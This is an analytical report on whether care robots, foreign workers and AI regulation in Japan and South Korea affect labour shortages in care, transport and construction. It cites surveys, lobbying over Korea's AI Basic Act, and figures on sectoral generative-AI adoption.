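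The staff ended up with more work. They had to move, clean, start and store the machines, repeatedly explain them to residents, and constantly watch them in use, according to Wright, who is quoted in Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?*. *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, Hundt's (2024) review of the book, says the robots also undermined the most meaningful parts of the job. The home's director decided that none of the three saved enough labour, and the home stopped using them.

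Surveys of several hundred homes give a more favourable picture of robots than Wright's close study of one home. Eggleston and colleagues analysed 857 nursing homes that answered a national survey in 2017, of which 26 percent had at least one robot. Well-run homes might be more likely to buy robots and also find it easier to hire, so simply comparing homes with and without robots would be misleading. The researchers instead compared homes in prefectures whose labour markets looked similar, some of which planned to subsidise many robots per home and others none. If homes in the prefectures with generous subsidies had more staff, the robots were probably the reason.

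According to this method, robots increased the number of care workers by 28 percent and nurses by 39 percent. All the growth was in part-time and other non-regular staff, while the number of regular staff did not change significantly. Homes with robots were 26 percentage points less likely to report trouble keeping staff, a problem for about a third of all homes.

These effects look too large to take at face value. In the simple comparison, homes with robots had only about 4 percent more care workers, a difference that could be due to chance. Eggleston and colleagues suggest that homes with the worst hiring problems are the most likely to buy robots, which would hide the benefit. That may well be true, but a few bed sensors or lifting aids seem unlikely to let a home double its non-regular care staff. The researchers also counted people rather than hours, so a home that replaced one full-time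 worker with two part-timers would appear to have added staff.

A later study, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston's *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2024), found much smaller effects. It surveyed the same homes in 2020 and 2022. Homes that doubled their monitoring robots, which alert staff when a resident gets up or falls, had about 3 percent more caregivers, or 1.2 people per home, according to a summary from the Cato Institute. Fewer staff quit, and residents had fewer bed sores and spent less time in restraints. But homes that used more robots to help residents move had more falls. The study had no equivalent of the subsidy comparison, so other changes in the homes could explain part of these results.

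The type of robot probably explains much of the disagreement with Wright. A sensor under a mattress needs little attention and can save a night worker a walk down the corridor, but a robotic seal or a humanoid needs someone to run the session. Among the homes surveyed in 2017, 15 percent had monitoring robots, 8 percent had machines for lifting and transferring residents, and only 3 percent had communication robots like Paro. Most homes that bought robots seem to have chosen the kind with the best evidence.

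The studies found more staff in homes with robots, which suggests that the robots did not let each worker look after more residents. Robots could still reduce the national shortage by making the job bearable for people who would otherwise leave care work or never take it up, but not by drawing staff from neighbouring homes. In a health ministry survey cited by Eggleston and colleagues, 14 percent of care workers who had quit gave back pain as a reason. Lifting robots could therefore help to keep some of them, but most had other reasons to leave.

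Care robots have spread in Japan since 2017. By 2019, 43 of the country's 47 prefectures subsidised them, and Eggleston and colleagues now describe them as relatively common. Newer physical AI may take on more of the work. A hospital in Nagoya has tried out a wheeled humanoid that carries dishes (Udinmwen, 2026, *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by 2040*). Starting with fetching and carrying is sensible because it saves staff time without having a machine handle a frail person. But washing, dressing and feeding people take up much of a care worker's day, and no study described here shows a robot doing these jobs at scale.

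### Foreign workers

Besides using robots, Japan recruits care workers from abroad and encourages more women and older people to take up care work, and many care homes use several of these approaches at once, according to Vogt and Koenig. In the survey by Eggleston and colleagues, 21 percent of homes with robots employed foreign staff, compared with 14 percent of homes without them. This is probably because homes that are short of staff try everything available, as the robots did not appear to cause the difference.

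The Japan International Cooperation Agency (JICA), the government's aid agency, estimated in 2024 that Japan would need 6.88 million foreign workers by 2040 and would be 970,000 short. JICA based the estimate on the workers required for the economy to grow by 1.24 percent a year, so slower growth or faster automation would reduce the number needed.

Japan had 2.57 million foreign workers in October 2025, 268,000 more than a year earlier. To reach JICA's figure, it would have to add about 290,000 a year, only slightly more than it adds now. Immigration on this scale is therefore practical, and it brings in people who can do all of a care worker's job.

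The obstacles to bringing in more foreign workers are largely political. In January 2026 Japan's cabinet set a ceiling of about 1.23 million people, up to March 2029, for its two main visa programmes for workers in sectors with shortages. Six months earlier, the Sanseito party had won 14 seats in the upper house election with the slogan "Japanese First", and the larger parties have since taken a harder line on foreign residents. Japan also has trouble keeping the workers it admits. Many of the migrant nurses who passed the national examination between 2008 and 2019 later left the country, and Eggleston and colleagues cite language requirements, workplace culture and demanding conditions as reasons.

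South Korea has cut its main quota for lower-skilled foreign workers from 165,000 in 2024 to 130,000 in 2025 and 80,000 in 2026. The government attributed the latest cut to fewer vacancies in manufacturing and construction, which suggests that part of the earlier shortage there was temporary. Demand for care workers, however, will keep rising as the population ages. A South Korean immigration research body expects a substantial shortage of them by 2028, according to Eggleston and colleagues. The government opened a trial visa route for foreign care workers in 2024 but limited it to 400 people a year.

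## Whether stronger safeguards would slow adoption

Korean companies have lobbied against the AI Basic Act since parliament passed it, and they have good evidence that its rules are unclear. There is much less evidence that AI rules keep AI out of care, transport and construction. Japan set no binding AI safety duties for businesses, yet these three sectors are among those that use generative AI least there.

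### The campaign over South Korea's AI Basic Act

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024. Five days later the Korea Internet Corporations Association criticised it in a paper titled *Promotion Laws That Block Industry*, according to Asia Business Daily's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*. Companies asked for more time, and at least one member of parliament proposed a delay until January 2029, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), a paper for the Stimson Center, a US think tank. The government kept the start date of January 2026 but suspended the fines.

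Opponents of the AI Basic Act often cite a survey in which only 2 percent of AI startups were ready for it. Startup Alliance, which lobbies for startups, surveyed 101 of them and published the result seven weeks before the act took effect. According to Asia Business Daily's *98% of AI Startups "Unprepared for AI Basic Act"*, 48.5 percent did not know the details and had not prepared, and another 48.5 percent knew about the act but had done too little. The sample is small and Startup Alliance had an interest in the result, but the finding is plausible because the ministry had not yet finalised the enforcement decree.

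Startup Alliance also asked which provision would restrict companies most. Certification of safety and reliability was the top answer, at 27.7 percent, ahead of transparency about training data, the high-impact rules and labelling. Yet KoreaTechDesk points out that the act relies mainly on companies assessing their own systems. Many startups seem to have feared a requirement that the act barely contains, which supports their complaint that the rules are hard to understand.

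Small companies have the most trouble complying with South Korea's AI Framework Act. Asia Business Daily's *Does This Qualify as High-Impact AI?* describes an employee who had to check 420 pages of rules and guidelines alone and could do almost nothing else. Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of the World's First AI Framework Act* reports that the head of the startup KODIT objected at a parliamentary roundtable in January 2026 that AI companies could be held responsible even when users remove a watermark. According to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026), Startup Alliance's co-head, Lim Jung-wook, told reporters that founders were asking "why do we have to be the first to do this?" The group also fears that companies will choose safer, less innovative products. If they do, the act's main drawback is that some products will never be built, and a survey cannot count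 those.

Larger companies have made more specific demands. In October 2026 the Federation of Korean Industries sent the ministry 19 requests, according to Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의* (2026). Among other things, it wants the government to:

- exempt AI that a company builds for its own staff and affiliates, unless it is high-impact
- hold a company responsible if it turns someone else's ordinary office tool into a high-impact service
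- narrow the definition of generative AI, so that software that only calculates scores or probabilities needs no label
- make developers give safety information to the companies that build on their AI, instead of publishing it
- finalise the detailed rules on safety duties.

The last two would not weaken protection much, and the fourth would replace the current duty to make an effort with a binding duty. The ministry published draft rules for high-impact AI in March and for the most powerful models in July, but had finalised neither by late October, nine months after the act took effect. Companies therefore still could not know exactly what to prepare. The ministry can fix this by finalising the rules, without giving up any safeguards.

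Suspending the fines has not solved the problem. Startup Alliance warned that deferred investigations and low fines would not remove the regulatory risk. In *AI 기본법에 따른 혁신과 규제 사이의 방향* (2025), the Center for Free Enterprise, a free-market institute, reported that companies welcomed the act for reducing policy uncertainty but feared a broad reading of "high-impact". Many companies, then, want a clear law, and a weaker law is not necessarily clearer.

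The government has promised more consistency. In November 2026 the National AI Strategy Committee decided that ministries should amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before proposing new AI laws, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026).

Startups also have concerns besides regulation. In September 2025 Startup Alliance asked 101 AI startups which government AI policies they had the highest hopes for. They ranked AI infrastructure first and regulatory reform second, according to Asia Business Daily's *Startup Alliance Publishes Report on "AI Policy Directions Expected by Startups"*.

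### Older rules that delay robots

Older laws may matter more than the AI Basic Act for the jobs that lack workers. *경제계 “피지컬 AI 지원법 연내 통과 시급”…내년 AI 정책과제 11건 건의* (류, 2026) reports that the Federation of Korean Industries' top AI request for 2027 is a special law to support physical AI, because separate laws now cover AI, robots and self-driving vehicles. Money Today's *From AI to entrepreneurial second chances* (2026) reports that Startup Alliance wants to combine the permits that different ministries require for such machines.

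Privacy law is the best example of a safeguard that slowed down a care robot. Developers of self-driving vehicles could train AI on original recordings, but robot developers had to blur faces and distort voices. An engineer told Segye Ilbo, in *AI·로봇 혁신 막는 낡은 규제… 글로벌 경쟁 뒤처진다* (2026), that a care robot has to learn from small movements of the eyebrows, mouth and eyes to judge how a person is doing. The engineer said the restriction made the AI less accurate and delayed research. This is one anonymous account from an interested party, but it explains how the rule causes the delay.

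Parliament changed that law on 20 August 2026, according to 권 (2026), *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야*. From six months after promulgation, developers will be able to use personal data they collected lawfully if anonymised or pseudonymised data is inadequate, the project serves a public need, and the privacy commission approves it. They must also take stronger precautions.

Previously, companies could use original recordings only in trials exempted by the government from particular rules. 권, a patent attorney, points out that the people who bore the risk had not applied to take part. In one such trial, unconscious trauma patients are recorded in emergency rooms and asked for consent afterwards. Care-home residents with dementia would be in a similar position, so a faster route for developers makes the commission's review more important.

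### What companies told Japan's working group

Six companies gave their views on Japan's planned revision on 11 November 2026, and 日本時事新聞 summarised three of the published submissions. Anthropic Japan called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported binding rules and government oversight for developers of frontier AI. It suggested mandatory reports of serious incidents and a risk report every six months. It also wanted regulators in several countries to accept the same evaluation and report.

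Google warned against rigid rules and asked Japan to avoid duties that apply before release. It wanted to limit incident reports to cases such as serious harm that had occurred in Japan. SB Intuitions, SoftBank's AI developer, asked the government to protect trade secrets and to cover foreign services equally. It argued that the burden would otherwise fall on companies that take precautions in Japan.

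These positions partly reflect the companies' interests. Anthropic already publishes risk reports, so a duty to do so would mean less extra work for it than for a rival that publishes none. SB Intuitions competes with foreign providers that are harder for Japan to regulate. The working group's draft a week later largely met both of SB Intuitions' requests, but its safety duties probably go further than Google wanted.

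日本時事新聞 reports that the three companies were concerned with trade secrets, duplicate reports and fair competition, and that none based its case on the labour shortage. These concerns would matter just as much in a country with a young population.

### Korean critics who want stronger protection

Other critics argue that the AI Basic Act hardly restricts companies. In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, the privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min calls it largely an "empty shell". Min quotes ministry documents on the draft decree, which state that suspending fines would have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". Lee adds that the maximum fine, about $20,000, means little to medium-sized and large companies. Lee proposes higher fines and phased enforcement instead of a longer suspension.

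In *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026), the lawyer 이근우 gives the usual reply that the government has suspended the penalties but not the duties. A company even needs records to prove it has checked whether its AI is high-impact. This is correct, and cautious companies will comply, but others may not, as Japan found with its voluntary inquiries.

Other critics focus on the people AI affects. At a seminar in November 2026, the lawyer 강지원 described a bank that builds its own AI to screen loan applicants. The bank could argue that it provides loans, not AI, so the act does not apply and it does not have to tell applicants about the AI. Applicants who do not know about the AI can hardly challenge its decision, according to ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (2026).

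강지원's concern and the Federation of Korean Industries' request for an exemption come from the same gap in the law but do not conflict. The federation wants to exempt internal AI only if it is not high-impact, and the act lists loan screening as a high-impact field. Parliament could exempt an internal tool that summarises documents and still cover the bank's use of AI to screen loans.

At the same seminar, 정준화 of the parliament's research service said that the act does too little to compensate victims or divide responsibility between developers and operators when AI agents or robots cause accidents. But 정준화 opposed adding rules solely in anticipation of a problem, and wanted their social and economic effects assessed first. Requiring human approval for every step would defeat the purpose of delegating work to AI. A care home might instead have to require staff approval each time a robot lifts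 a resident, but not each time it fetches towels.

Lee reports that the National Human Rights Commission warned that the unclear decree would create gaps and loopholes. Civil-society groups also object that the act, unlike the EU's, does not ban any use of AI. Defenders can reply that other Korean laws already ban some of the worst uses, such as sexual deepfakes and deepfakes about an election campaign in the 90 days before the vote. That approach works for known abuses, but new ones remain legal until parliament bans them.

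Critics of regulation and critics of weak protection both doubt that some of the act's requirements are effective. Lee writes that its assessments and reports do little to ensure that the resulting AI is safe. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank that worries about overregulation, argues in *통합적 접근의 명암* (2025) that labels, computing thresholds and high-impact reporting add paperwork rather than accountability. Testing how many falls a fall detector misses would probably protect residents better than a notice that it contains AI, and buyers could also use the result.

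Members of parliament have proposed both loosening and tightening the act. Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, they introduced nine bills to amend it, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One would drop the labelling requirement for simple editing such as colour correction, while another would make companies limit in advance what their AI agents may do.

### Unions and workers

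One proposed amendment, from 전종덕 of the left-wing Progressive Party and ten colleagues, would classify AI as high-impact if it strongly influences which jobs and tasks workers get or how employers manage them. The act lists hiring as a high-impact field, but not the treatment of workers after they are hired. The bill's supporters fear excessive control of workers and less secure jobs.

In January 2026, after Hyundai Motor presented plans to use its Atlas humanoid robots in car factories, the company's union declared that not one robot could enter the workplace without an agreement between workers and management. This dispute is about replacing workers, which the simplest version of the shortage argument assumes will not happen. Hyundai's factory jobs are well paid and sought after, so the company can fill them without robots.

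A union veto could still affect other sectors if it delayed the development of robots that care homes or builders might later buy. But strong unions do not always mean fewer robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo found more robots in countries with stronger labour-market institutions. An agreement on retraining and job security might also make workers more willing to accept robots.

### Copyright and safety in Japan

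Much of the criticism of Japan's AI policy is about copyright, which is a separate issue from safety. The Cabinet Office received 4,557 comments on its plans for an AI law, 93 percent of them from individuals, according to its own summary. The 38 organisations and companies that commented included associations of newspaper publishers, record companies and anime workers.

Japan's Copyright Act generally lets developers train AI on published works without permission. The Yomiuri, Nikkei and Asahi newspapers sued the US company Perplexity in August 2025 over its AI search service's use of their articles. Stronger rights for creators might make AI that writes text or makes pictures more expensive, but they would hardly affect fall sensors or driverless lorries. Copyright complaints are therefore weak evidence about whether safety rules would worsen the labour shortage.

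Safety critics ask who can check an AI system. Yousuke Okada (岡田陽介), head of the AI company ABEJA, told the Japanese government's AI strategy panel in October 2026 that AI alone cannot guarantee safety, and that companies cannot verify what happens inside the third-party services they use. Existing laws would still govern most such problems after the revision. These laws may be enough for medical devices, but they do not help a care home that buys an ordinary monitoring system it cannot test.

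### Does regulation explain Japan's low use of AI?

Japan offers a partial test of whether regulation is holding back AI. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office gave the government's AI strategy panel figures on generative AI by sector, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026). The figures come from a July 2025 web survey of 96,156 workers by the research company 情報通信総合研究所.

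| Sector | Workers whose employer used or was testing generative AI |
|---|---|
| Information and communications | 46.8% |
| Finance | 38.5% |
| Energy | 32.3% |
| Manufacturing | 30.5% |
| Public administration | 25.6% |
| Education | 20.6% |
| Construction | 17.7% |
| Logistics and transport | 12.4% |
| Medicine, care and welfare | 8.9% |

The Cabinet Office counted employers as AI users if they had introduced AI throughout the organisation, in some departments or only for staff who wanted it, or if they were still running trials. The figures therefore overstate regular use. They also leave out robots and other kinds of AI, so a care home with bed sensors but no chatbot would count as a non-user.

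All nine sectors were subject to the same general AI policy, which carried no fines, but use in the top sector was five times that in the bottom one. Sector laws do not explain the pattern well either, since finance and medicine and care are both heavily regulated, yet finance came second and medicine and care came last. The type of work explains it better, because generative AI helps most with documents and code, and bank staff work with far more of those than lorry drivers do.

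International comparisons also give little support to the idea that light rules are enough to drive adoption. Japan's industry ministry (2026), in *経済産業省のAI政策のご紹介*, cites a survey published in June 2025 in which 58.5 percent of US companies had introduced or were testing generative AI, compared with less than half in both Japan and Germany. Germany is subject to the EU's AI Act, although most of the Act's duties did not yet apply. Japan had no comparable law, so something other than AI regulation must have held Japanese companies back.

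In *AIの現状と課題* (2025), a talk that included personal views, Shoji Watanabe suggested that Japanese organisations are slow to adopt AI because they do not see its benefits, worry that it will malfunction and lack IT specialists. Watanabe said specialists are scarce because Japanese companies tend to outsource software development. The talk attributed Japan's slow development of AI to other problems, including shortages of investment, training data and skilled staff, but did not list regulation.

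Defenders of light regulation can reply that Japan might have fallen even further behind under stricter rules, and the figures cannot rule this out. Care homes without IT staff may also be the least able to cope with new legal duties, and suppliers could pass on their compliance costs. But neither South Korea's act nor Japan's planned revision would give a typical care home much extra paperwork.

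Safeguards might even encourage adoption. *中間とりまとめ* (2025), the interim report of the Japanese government's AI advisers, noted widespread anxiety about AI and low use compared with other countries, and concluded that Japan needed to ensure transparency and proper use to advance AI. This is plausible where people fear malfunctions, since a manager who can rely on an independent test takes less of a risk. But the report did not show that anxiety causes the low use, and a safeguard that does not make AI more reliable would give managers little reason to buy AI systems.

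### Public opinion

Many people in Japan use AI despite their worries. In February 2026, the secretariat of the government's Consumer Commission surveyed 1,442 users of generative AI aged 10 and over, with equal numbers of men and women in each age group, according to its *生成ＡＩ利用者の利用実態に関するアンケート結果* (2026). More than half said they trusted generative AI. About 60 percent worried about false information, and similar shares worried about privacy and about losing their ability to think and judge, according to 客観日本's *10代中心 55％に利用者急増 内閣府消費者委員会生成 AI調査* (2026). Yet 57 percent said AI had improved their lives, while 1.5 percent said it had made their lives worse.

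The survey left out people who avoid AI, so it probably overstates public trust. But 55 percent of the 30,001 people screened for the survey used generative AI, far above the share of care and transport workers whose employers had adopted it the year before. Public distrust is therefore unlikely to be the main reason these sectors use so little AI.

South Koreans seem less worried about AI than people in other countries. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Only 16 percent of South Koreans were more concerned than excited, the lowest share of any country surveyed. But this question measures general mood, and someone who is excited about AI may still want compensation if a robot injures their parent.
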